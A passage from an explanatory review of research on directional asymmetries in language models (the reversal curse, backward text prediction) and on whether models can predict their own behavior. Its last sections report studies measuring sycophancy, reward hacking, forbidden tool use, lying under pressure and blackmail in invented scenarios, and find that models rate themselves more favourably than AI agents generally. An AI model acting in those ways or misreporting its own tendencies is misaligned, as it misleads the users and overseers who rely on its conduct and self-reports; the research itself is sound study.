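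Separate entries are compatible with the theory about diffusion models, even though that theory relies on shared storage. In the theory, the same connection from Bob to Alice is used whether Bob is to the left or the right of the gap. The connection from Alice to Bob is a different number. Diffusion training strengthens both because it sometimes hides Alice and sometimes hides Bob. This account fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' results and the simple model with its separate blocks of weights.

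### Recognizing the answer in a list

Models that can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list, depending on how they learned the fact. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer for open questions, and the percentage of correct choices for multiple choice.

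| Order in training | Open, asked for description | Open, asked for name | Choice of description | Choice of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

The first row shows that a model can often recognize a name it can hardly ever recall. The second row is stranger because, after reading that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, the model could usually name him without help but did little better than guessing when his name was one of four options.

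Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and the models mostly wrote a sentence that began with a name, even when the question gave a description. This works well if the training text put names first, because the model can recall the description for each name on the list and check it against the question. If the training text put descriptions first, the model can't recall them from the names.

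A model can therefore succeed on multiple choice without a backward connection, because the list supplies the candidates and the model can check each one by recalling a fact in the forward direction. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of training the habit away, with little success.

### How large the gap is in recent models

In the largest recent test, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer to a direct question is whatever the article mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is what it mentions first. To check whether a model had stored a fact at all, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the missing answer. The strongest models completed 95% to 98% of the passages.

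Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer of their stored facts when asked in reverse. GPT-5's gap was nine points. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, narrowing the gap to two. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find a fact it has already stored. Reasoning could also let the model make its own list of candidates, such as bands from the same city, and check each in the forward direction.

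In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But the models could have checked each option in the forward direction, as Lin and colleagues' models seem to have done, so the result doesn't show whether they store a backward connection.

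The gap is much smaller than in 2023, but the two tests measure different things. Wikipedia's facts appear in many other texts, some of which mention the entities in the opposite order, so GPT-5 may have learned them in both orders. Small models from 2024 and 2025, such as the versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 that Ma, Coda-Forno and their colleagues used, still scored close to zero after ordinary training on facts in one order. Researchers would have to train the leading models of late 2026 on new facts in a single order to find out whether they are different.

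Practicing different forms of question can help a model retrieve facts it learns later. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model on facts in five forms, such as "The capital of X is Y" and "The capital of X:" followed by the answer, and another model on plain statements only. Both then learned the same new facts as plain statements. They completed plain statements about the new facts almost equally well, but the model trained on five forms did much better on the other forms. This benefit doesn't seem to extend to reversal under ordinary training, since Berglund and colleagues' models had practice with other reversed facts and still failed.

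### Identifying a chatbot from its behavior

One experiment seems to contradict the reversal curse. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, but no examples of its behavior. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name.

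This kind of abduction is "out of context" because the descriptions are in the weights, not the prompt. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and gave the next most common chatbot name less than 1% of the time.

The evidence is limited, however. GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it had seen any replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give the right name. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

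In a second experiment, the researchers gradually trained GPT-4o to use words that begin with vowels. A GPT-4o already trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached the same level after four rounds as an ordinary GPT-4o did after seven. It called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less often in later rounds. The descriptions affected what it learned, but not necessarily because it had inferred which chatbot it was supposed to be.

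The experiment also isn't a clean test of the reversal curse. Some of the training questions described a behavior and asked which chatbot has it, for example by asking which one to talk to for replies in German. GPT-4o had therefore already been trained to go from German to Pangolin. It still had to connect actual German sentences with the description "replies in German" on its own. That requires inferring a stored description from examples, but it doesn't require recalling a fact in an order that was absent from training. A cleaner test would use only training sentences that name the chatbot before describing what it does.

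## Does the asymmetry come from the text, the network or the problem?

Different asymmetries have different sources. Language models find ordinary text slightly harder to predict from right to left than from left to right, and this small gap seems to come from the text. Some problems are harder backward because many causes can have the same effect, while others are easier backward. The reversal curse comes largely from the network and its training. There is little evidence that networks have a more general weakness with backward inference, and an experiment that seemed to find one may mostly have measured the difficulty of the problem.

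### The same text from both ends

We can break the probability of a passage into steps starting from either end. For a passage of three tokens, a, b and c, the left-to-right and right-to-left products are:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b)

P(a, b, c) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c)

Both products give the probability of the whole passage, so they must be equal. A model that assigned the true probabilities would therefore have the same total loss in both directions. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for passages of any length and for any fixed order of the tokens, even a scrambled one.

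The individual steps can still differ a lot. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with a text of the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9. For the passage 3 × 4 = 12, the table shows the probability of each digit, given the digits the model has already read.

| Digit | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/9 | 1 |
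| 4 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4/12 |
| 2 | 1 | 12/81 |
| Product of all four | 1/81 | 1/81 |

When the model reads from the left, both factors are unpredictable, but they determine the answer. Reading from the right, it first has to predict the answer, which is 12 in four of the 81 multiplications. If the answer is 12, it then has to guess which of those four it is reading. This is harder than multiplying, but the total uncertainty is the same in both directions because 12 was easier to predict than a pair of factors.

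### How large the gap is in ordinary text

Real models only approximate the true probabilities, and they do so slightly better from left to right. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text with the same settings. One model in each pair predicted the next token and the other predicted the previous one. For models with 405 million weights, the loss in English was 2.880 forward and 2.902 backward, a difference of 0.76%. In French it was 2.788 forward and 2.862 backward, a difference of 2.65%. These small differences mean that the forward model typically gave the correct token about 2% more probability in English and 8% more in French.

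The table shows how much higher the backward loss was, in percent, for models of different sizes.

| Millions of weights | 4.9 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 55.6 | 162 | 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| French | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.07 | 2.65 |

The gap also grew when the models could see more text at once, from 16 tokens to 512. This suggests the gap depends on connections between distant words, which very small models mostly miss. In separate runs on eight languages, the gap ranged from 0.6% in English to 2.4% in French and Greek, always in favor of reading forward.

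This gap probably comes from the text. A network receives only a sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design depends on which end a person would read first. If two identical networks learn a text and its reversal unequally well, the difference must lie in the sequences. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found the gap in two older kinds of network, GRUs and LSTMs, except in the smallest ones trained on English. When they reversed the characters of the Greek and French texts before splitting them into tokens, the gap reversed too, so the tokenization did not cause it.

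Luo and colleagues later found the same with tighter controls. They trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward models did slightly better than the backward ones, and the gap widened with model size. The scrambled order was much harder to learn than either. When the models had to pick which of two versions of a study's abstract reported the real result, the forward and backward models did about equally well.

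Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to attention, since their forward and backward models both favored the nearest and the most distant tokens. Scrambling moves related words apart, so this preference explains why it hurts performance. It explains less about the gap between the forward and backward models, because their attention patterns were much alike.

The gap persists in larger models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights on 350 billion tokens, and the loss was 2.1% to 2.4% higher from right to left. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, also found a higher loss in right-to-left models with up to 7 billion weights. The two products above imply that the average uncertainty is the same in both directions, so the words after a token must contain as much information about it overall as the words before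 it, but be harder for a model to use. *LEDOM* attributes the gap to the earlier words being more informative on average, which can't be right as stated.

A fair comparison of forward and backward models requires training both from scratch. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) instead took models already trained on ordinary text and continued their training on reversed text. The loss started high, dropped quickly and stayed above the forward loss, but the earlier training favored the forward direction.

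### Why text might be harder to learn backward

Papadopoulos and colleagues offer two related explanations. The first is that some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. They trained forward and backward models on pairs of prime numbers below 100,000, each pair followed by its product. Multiplying the primes is much easier than recovering them from the product. A perfect predictor would have a total loss of about 17.6 nats in either direction. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, so a choice between five equally likely options amounts to ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.) The forward model's loss was 22.2 nats, and the backward model's was about 30. Most of the backward model's excess loss came from the larger prime, because it had learned almost nothing about how to infer that prime from the product.

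Luo and colleagues object that this experiment reverses the logic of a problem instead of the order of its tokens. The objection doesn't seem to apply, because both models read the same strings from opposite ends.

Ordinary text rarely requires anyone to factor large numbers, so the second explanation, which concerns sparse rules, matters more. A rule is sparse if each output depends on only a few inputs, and the reverse of a sparse rule is usually less sparse. Suppose we turn four binary digits into four new ones. The first new digit copies the first old one, and each later new digit is 1 if the old digit in that position differs from the one before it, and 0 otherwise. Each new digit depends on at most two old ones. But to recover the fourth old digit we need all four new ones, because we have to start from the first digit and count the changes after it.

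In tests, models learned sparse rules more easily than dense ones. After learning one rule, a model also adapted better to a small change in that rule when reading forward than when reading backward. With six changes, the forward loss was 0.367 and the backward loss was 0.387.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that human languages favor the forward direction because people learn and teach them in that direction. New expressions that are simple to learn from left to right would spread more easily, and the same expressions would be more complicated from right to left. This is plausible, but the supporting experiments use artificial languages, and nobody has shown that English or French has the required structure.

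*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the training objective favors neither direction, so any preference must come from the data or from other training signals. This fits the evidence. But the paper also predicts that models trained on ordinary and reversed text will have indistinguishable learning curves, and measurements show a gap between them. The proof reverses both the text and the direction in which the network reads it, so the network still receives the same tokens in the same order. The proof therefore can't establish that a text is equally easy to learn from either end.

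### Random strings

To test whether the network itself makes backward inference harder, we need data without grammar, meaning or familiar facts. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) used 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings of letters and digits. In each pair, the first string, A, is matched with only one second string, B, but each B is shared by K different As, where K is called the branching factor.

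When K = 5, there are 40,000 different strings A and 8,000 different strings B. The forward task is to give B when shown A, which has only one right answer, so the entropy floor is zero. The backward task is to give A when shown B. Five answers are equally likely, so even the best guess is right only 20% of the time, and the floor is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. A model's excess loss is its loss minus the floor for the task, and it measures how far the model is from perfect.

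Sahasrabudhe compared GPT-2 trained from scratch, GPT-2 with its standard English pretraining, and a multilayer perceptron, which is a simpler network that processes all eight characters at once. The table shows the excess loss in nats.

| Network | K = 1, forward | K = 1, backward | K = 5, forward | K = 5, backward | K = 8, forward | K = 8, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 from scratch | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
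| GPT-2 with earlier training | 3.03 | 3.04 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

At K = 5, the gap between directions was 1.16 nats for GPT-2 trained from scratch and about 0.22 for the perceptron. Sahasrabudhe concludes that much of GPT-2's gap comes from the transformer and the way it learns, since the perceptron was trained on the same data.

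The results could have another explanation. With the entropy floors added back, the backward loss of GPT-2 trained from scratch hardly changed across the three values of K (3.60, 3.68 and 3.65). The gap opened because the forward loss fell from 3.60 to 0.91 and then 0.67. With a larger K, the forward task has fewer different answers, and each appears more often in training. At K = 5, the model must learn to write 8,000 strings in the forward task and 40,000 in the backward one. Subtracting the entropy floor corrects for the ambiguity of the backward question but not for this difference.

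The comparison with the perceptron is also uneven. The perceptron went through the data 50 times, compared with 20 for GPT-2, and its learning rate was ten times higher. It learned all the tasks much better, which leaves less room for a gap. GPT-2's gap nearly disappeared when the model was first trained on English, and it reversed at K = 8, even though the architecture was the same.

With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the gap between the forward and backward directions depended on the number of added weights. At K = 5, excess loss was 1.52 nats lower in the backward direction with the smallest set and 1.33 nats higher with the largest. So the architecture alone can't explain the result.

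The direction of reading also stays the same throughout the experiment, because in both tasks the model sees one string and then writes the other from left to right. The experiment therefore tests whether going from one string to many is harder to learn than going from many to one, which is a different question from why text is harder to predict from the end.

### When a clue removes the ambiguity

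In a later experiment, *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), the same researcher found the opposite gap. Each string B was again shared by K strings A, but the backward question now included a two-character clue showing which A was meant, so it had a single answer and an entropy floor of zero.

The model, a small transformer with about 600,000 weights, learned the backward task in two stages. It first ignored the clue and gave each of the K candidates equal probability, which kept its loss near ln K for a long time. Then it learned to use the clue, and the loss fell to nearly zero. How long this took depended on the number of training pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it took about 1,600 steps, whether K was 5 or 36.

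The table shows how many training steps the model needed before it had mostly learned each task.

| K | Forward | Backward, with the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,650 | 600 |
| 10 | 5,400 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 3,200 |
| 36 | 13,050 | 7,600 |

The model learned the backward task 1.7 to 4.4 times faster than the forward task. Sahasrabudhe suggests that pairs with the same B help the model learn a shared way of using the clue, while the forward task requires memorizing each pair separately. But the forward answers were also longer, six characters instead of four. Each result comes from a single run, though the pattern was the same for all four values of K.

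The forward task had fewer different answers here too, so the number of answers can't alone determine which direction is harder. The length of the answers, the clue and the amount of training may all matter. Together, the two experiments show only that a transformer can learn either direction faster, depending on the task, so they don't support a built-in preference for forward inference.

### Many causes, one effect

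Outside the laboratory, K is the number of causes that could have produced an effect. If a website crash could have five equally likely causes and looks the same whichever one produced it, the best possible guess at the cause is right only 20% of the time.

A model that has learned the base rates can predict the cause much better than one that has learned only the list of causes. If overloads account for 80% of crashes and the other four causes for 5% each, guessing an overload is right 80% of the time, and the entropy floor falls from 1.61 nats to 0.78.

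Zhang and colleagues separated this kind of difficulty from the direction of reading. They trained models from scratch on multiplications of four-digit numbers, some with the factors first and some with the product first. The left-to-right model did better when the factors came first, and the right-to-left model did better when the product came first. In both cases, the better model went from the factors to their product, so the direction of the problem mattered more than the direction of the text.

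Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains some of their results on ordinary multiple-choice tests. The left-to-right models chose the answer that was most probable given the question, and the right-to-left models chose the answer that made the question most probable. Despite their higher loss on text, the right-to-left models scored higher on 4 of 11 tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the 8-billion-weight models scored 31.7% from right to left and 25.0% from left to right. On HellaSwag, which asks how a description continues, they scored 49.2% from right to left and 71.6% from left to right.

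The direction with less uncertainty usually gave better results, but two of the four tests that the right-to-left models won, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, were exceptions. The scoring method may also have helped the right-to-left models. A left-to-right model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "dog" and "puppy", which can make a correct answer look improbable. Right-to-left models avoid this by scoring the question, which is worded the same for every option. Their wins therefore don't show that reasoning from answers to questions is generally better.

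### When the backward question is easier

Causes aren't always more uncertain than effects. Yin and colleagues give a general formula for comparing the two directions, in which H stands for average uncertainty:

H(effect | cause) − H(cause | effect) = H(effect) − H(cause)

Of two events, the one that is more uncertain at the start is harder to predict from the other. In the website example, overloads occur in 5% of hours and crashes in 14%, so crashes are more uncertain. Across all hours, about 0.33 nats of uncertainty remain when we predict whether the site crashes from whether it was overloaded, and only 0.12 when we infer overloads from crashes. The best forward guess is right in 90% of hours and the best backward guess in 95%. The backward question was harder earlier, with the best guess right only 68% of the time, because we asked it only about hours with a crash. When the site is up,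 there was almost certainly no overload, so including those hours makes the backward question easier.

Backward inference has a larger advantage when the effect is complicated and the cause is simple. Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a cluttered table. Predicting the next picture means predicting the position and appearance of everything in it. But someone who sees the pictures from before and after can infer the push by looking only at the cup and the robot's arm.

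Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, work out when this is true. They compare a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, with a backward model, which infers the action from two successive states. Suppose S numbers describe the state, A numbers describe the action, and the backward model needs only R of the S numbers. Both models learn from n labeled examples. The expected squared errors, both measured as errors in the predicted state, then satisfy:

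forward error / backward error ≥ (S + A)/(2R) × S/A × r² × (n − 2R − 1)/(n − S − A − 1)

Here r measures the random changes in the scene relative to the error caused by ambiguity about the action. For example, if S = 20, A = 2, R = 3, r = 1 and n = 40 examples, the forward error is at least 71 times as large. With 400 examples, the factor drops to about 38. With 40 examples and r = 0.1, the formula gives 0.7, which doesn't guarantee any advantage.

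The backward model therefore benefits most when few features of the scene matter, when the rest of the scene changes unpredictably, and when labeled examples are scarce. The derivation assumes that the world follows linear rules with normally distributed noise and that the relevant features reveal the action. The second assumption can fail if, for example, a robot pushes a locked door and nothing moves, because the pictures may look the same as if the robot had stood still.

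Liu and colleagues tested each condition in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. To compare the models on the same measure, they ran each inferred action in the simulator and checked the resulting state. The backward model did better with every amount of data from 400 to 2,000 examples, and its lead was largest with little data. It also stayed accurate when they raised the number of objects from 6 to 14 or added floor tiles that changed color at random, while the forward model got worse. The backward model is given the outcome that the forward model has to predict, so these results are evidence about the two problems and don't show that networks are inherently better at backward inference.

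Models that work with both images and language show a similar difference. *Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) first tested nine such models without extra training. A model chose correctly if it assigned a higher probability to a real sequence of picture, action and picture than to an altered one. The models mostly scored near chance (50%) in both directions. When the altered sequence had a random action, the best model chose correctly only 60% of the time.

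After fine-tuning, the models became much better at naming the action between two pictures. One model's descriptions rose from 0.05 to 0.45 on a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Qiu and colleagues report that learning to generate the next picture was substantially harder, though it is unclear how much harder because the two tasks are scored differently. Part of the reason may be that a picture has many details, while an action can be described in a few words.

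The researchers then used the easier direction to teach the harder one. A fine-tuned model labeled the actions in about 45 hours of video, and models that also trained on these labels scored 7% to 13% higher at predicting the next picture.

### Which source explains which gap

These results make it possible to sort the gaps from the earlier tests, although several have more than one source.

| Gap | Most likely source | Main reason |
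|---|---|---|
| Higher loss when reading text from right to left | Text | It appears in different kinds of network and flips when the text does |
| Errors on stories that mention the effect first | Text and network | The causes are the same, but models rely on the usual order |
| Failure to recall facts in reverse | Network and its training | The same models succeed when the fact is in the prompt |
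| Failure to find a hidden number in school math (2023 models) | Network and its training | Each problem has exactly one answer |
| Low scores on open-ended explanations | Problem and scoring | Several explanations may fit |
| Advantage in naming an action from two pictures | Problem | The action is simpler than the picture |

The reversal curse is the clearest case where the network matters, though the order of facts in the training text matters too. The reversed questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since the models that Calderon and colleagues tested did no worse on them in multiple choice. The increase in loss from reading backward is also too small to explain the curse. A model whose loss is 2% higher has learned nearly as much about the text, while a model with the reversal curse may recall almost nothing in reverse.

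The two random-string experiments do not show how much the network adds to the asymmetry when the cause is ambiguous. To find out, researchers would have to match the two tasks in the length of their answers and the number of different answers, then train until neither loss falls any further. If the backward loss then stayed further above its floor than the forward loss did, the network would be the likely reason.

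## Can models predict what they will do?

Models can learn to predict simple features of their own short answers, sometimes better than another model trained on the same facts. They are much worse at predicting how they tend to behave across many situations. In a September 2026 study of nine kinds of behavior, models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Self-prediction can be hard even though it is forward inference, going from an input to the output the model would produce.

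### Two ways to predict an answer

Suppose we ask a model what the second letter of its answer would be if a user told it to name an animal. The network might internally arrive at "cat" and read off the "a". Binder, Chua and colleagues call this self-simulation in *Looking Inward* (2024). The model could instead apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave. If it has learned that assistants usually name cats or dogs, it can guess "a" or "o" without working out its own answer.

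A model that simulates itself can capture its own quirks, whereas a general theory predicts much the same for every assistant. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have gone wrong by relying on a general theory. It was asked to estimate how often its solution to a programming problem would call one of Python's common built-in functions. It reasoned that such problems are usually solved with max() and answered 92%. In five attempts, it called one of these functions only once.

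A correct self-prediction doesn't show which method the model used. Researchers look for privileged access, which is information about itself that a model has and an equally informed outside observer lacks. A model that correctly names OpenAI as its maker probably learned this in training, and any model can work out that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, so neither answer is evidence of privileged access. In the usual test, researchers train two models on the same examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model then predicts its own behavior better than the second does, it has probably used something that was not in the examples.

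### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and reported the first large positive result. They asked each model for a property of its answer, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that brings in more money. Predicting the whole answer would have been too easy, because the model could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt quoted in it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a similar task, in which a model predicts one of the first ten words of its answer. In both tests, the models had to predict without a chain of thought.

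Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, after training on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples would probably not have eliminated the difference, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in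 predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

Training also brought the models' predictions closer to the full range of probabilities, even though the training examples gave only the most likely answer. For example, if a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, but the training example gives only "a". In the animal task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behavior, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

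In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized facts about its old behavior, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often than the new.

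The models succeeded only when the answers were short. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write, the sentiment of a movie review or the length of a response. This is consistent with self-simulation, because the network may be able to work out one word internally before it answers but is unlikely to work out a whole story. Training also did not consistently improve results on a broader test of the models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances.

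Even for short answers, the advantage in self-prediction sometimes disappeared. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this behavior was fairly predictable.

### The similarity objection

A model might predict itself well just because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. If two models have learned the same habits, each will predict the other's behavior well. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so a near copy of the model would be a fairer outside observer.

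In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this comparison with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model can use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near copy's.

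A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After the researchers accounted for similarity, the answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better than expected. The researchers got the same result when the models had to choose between two possible next words.

This doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves and asked about grammar and word choice instead of the models' future answers. In the grammar test, the answers also correlated only weakly with the probabilities (at most 0.25, even within the same model), so any advantage would have been hard to detect. But *Looking Inward* does lack a control. Binder and colleagues would have a stronger case if their models had also beaten near copies trained on the same examples.

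The objection is compatible with self-simulation. A model guessing what another assistant would say may also start from what it would say itself, and this will work best if the two are similar. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at predicting themselves than other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. But it doesn't take the results as evidence that models are aware of how they process information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model that simulates itself has privileged access, but that introspection in a strong sense would also require it to represent its own internal states as such.

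A stricter definition of introspection would exclude most of these self-predictions. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Instead of asking GPT-4o to predict the second letter of its answer, an outsider can give it the original prompt and read the answer, which takes about as much computation and is more reliable.

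### Would this edit change your answer?

In more recent tests, researchers often ask a model whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The best models of early 2026 could still get this wrong in simple cases. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school math problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

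This example comes from a benchmark with nine types of questions about a model's own behavior. Zeng and colleagues compared each score with the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting no change. Current models beat the rule but were far from perfect, and further training improved models from three families.

The evidence for privileged access was inconsistent. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, even though both had trained on the task. In another, between Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the models had an advantage in predicting themselves.

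In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behavior and each other's. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model itself. In a separate test, Qwen3 8B and a much larger Qwen model predicted only about as well after training as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations but had not trained on the task.

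Privileged access may be easier to find in other tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learned to explain their own internal computations better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behavior better than other models' explanations did. But explaining an answer better than other models can doesn't show that a model can predict an answer it hasn't yet given.

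### Asking models about their tendencies

People who ask a model what it would do often want to know about a general tendency, such as whether it gives in to pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests such tendencies with nine evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias, knowledge, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail in invented company scenarios. In the other two, the model works as an airline's customer service agent, and the measures are how often it breaks the airline's rules and how often it passes the customer to a human.

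Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions are school and university subjects. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject after a user disagreed. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition also scores 0.

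The test had twelve entries. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to low. The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| Model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
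| Model about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Model about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| Model about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model about AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
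| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Denial partly explains the 0.04. When Llama 3.3 70B had to say how often it would give in to a user, it answered 0%, which can't show which subjects it gives in on most. Models did better, with a correlation of 0.22, when they only had to choose which of two situations would make them more likely to act a certain way. But denial can't be the whole explanation, because models that saw the exact items still gained nothing from being the subject of the question. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the two questions worked about equally well.

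The 0.35 figure doesn't show that a typical outside model predicts a model better than the model predicts itself, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. A more direct test compares each model's answers with its own behavior and with other models' behavior. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, the correlation with the model's own behavior should be clearly higher.

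A model can show self-knowledge only if its behavior differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behavior is specific to it as

specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between its rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that random variation in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for knowledge, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but it reached about 0.97 in the airline tests. So in some evaluations there was a lot for a model to know about itself, and its answers mostly missed it. The airline tests are also the hardest to predict, however, because the model sees only the start of a long interaction.

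In a small exception, models that saw the exact items made predictions that still had a correlation of 0.12 with their own behavior after the researchers accounted for other models' average behavior. This could be self-knowledge, or the models could have noticed something about the items that the average missed.

### A flattering bias

Models consistently rated themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On knowledge, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher.

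The bias often pushed answers all the way to zero, which erased the differences between situations. Subtracting 15 points from every estimate would have preserved those differences and left the correlations unchanged. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. Models tended to state a policy ("I would not") when asked about themselves and to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical agent. This helps explain why the general question produced better predictions when models had only a description of the situation.

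Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher in the frontier models than in the smaller ones, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones, but the frontier models' predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the frontier models' own. These results can't rule out a small improvement, and the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

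### What a self-description leaves out

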